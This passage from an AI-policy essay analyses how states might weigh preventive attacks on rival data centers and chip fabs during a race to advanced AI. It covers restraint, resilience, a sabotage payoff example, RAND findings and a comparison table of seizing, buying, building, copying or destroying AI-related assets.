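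A more fundamental problem is deciding when to attack. A data center built to serve ordinary customers can also train a dangerous model, so a government could mistake commercial growth for a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear missile launch is hard to confuse with normal business. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack in favor of a strategy of mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

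Restraint can be difficult even when both sides would benefit from it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game in which each ends up sabotaging the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side gains 10 if both hold back. If only one commits sabotage, it gains 12 and its victim gains 2. If both do, each gains 4. Each side gains more by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 10.

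Resilience is another way to reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to advanced AI without disaster, whoever develops it first, partly by making its AI industry harder to disable. But MAIM depends on data centers being easy to attack, so every backup site that makes a surprise attack less useful also weakens the threat that is supposed to stop a reckless project. Which effect matters more depends on whether governments have more to fear from being attacked by rivals or from the AI those rivals might build.

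### War to stop a rival and war for gain

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, so it cares about keeping an asset from the rival (denial value) rather than using the asset itself (use value). Analysts often confuse preventive war with conquest because both can begin with an attack on the same fab or data center.

The sums for a strike are quite different because they don't depend on what the target could produce for an occupier. Suppose a government thinks that domination by a rival would cost it as much as a nuclear war, $100 trillion in the earlier example. A strike that lowered the chance of domination from 20 to 15 percent would be worth $5 trillion. If the strike also carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, that risk would cost $10 trillion, so the government should not attack. Another government that thought the same strike would lower the chance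 from 60 to 20 percent would value it at $40 trillion and might go ahead.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely. They found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding but refers to preventive attacks, which need not grow into wars.

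The result could be explained by the fact that a state that already has AGI knows it works and may feel confident of winning, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a prediction. The result also means that the leading AI country could be the one to attack, whereas Monteiro and Debs expect the danger to come from a weaker state whose growth the stronger one is restricting. Both could happen in the same rivalry, since a leader trying to keep its monopoly would probably start with export controls.

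In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in the revised RAND paper: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

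Clark points out that the more convincingly people warn leaders that powerful AI will decide the balance of power, the more reason those leaders have to consider an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct a similar argument at people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then rivals have good reason to use force before the United States gets it.

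Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go this far. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so many policymakers will treat it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, which would make the overconfidence that Lindsay describes more likely.

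They expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war could have both motives, and the proposal to wreck TSMC's fabs would weaken only the profit motive.

### The five options compared

The ratings below are judgments for a large, fairly rich state and assume the asset is in another country. The best option depends on the asset and the seller's reliability, but seizure is rarely the best way for such a state to increase production.

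| Asset | Seize | Buy or rent | Build | Copy | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | Poor without foreign parts and servicing | Best while exports continue | Takes years; hard without ASML's machines | Partial: methods spread, experience doesn't | Long-lasting harm to a rival, and to the attacker too |
| Data centers | Valuable for a few years if intact; few are within reach | Best while the supplier allows it | About two years, if chips are available | Works for models, not for chips | Cheap, but a rich rival can rebuild |
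| Mines | Pays soonest where the ore needs little equipment | Usually cheapest | Needs a deposit at home; refineries can go almost anywhere | Helps with refining methods only | Weak if other mines can replace the supply |
| Power plants | Poor while fighting threats the grid | Possible only over connected power lines | Usually best | Seldom needed; companies sell the designs | Immediate harm, until the victim finds other power |
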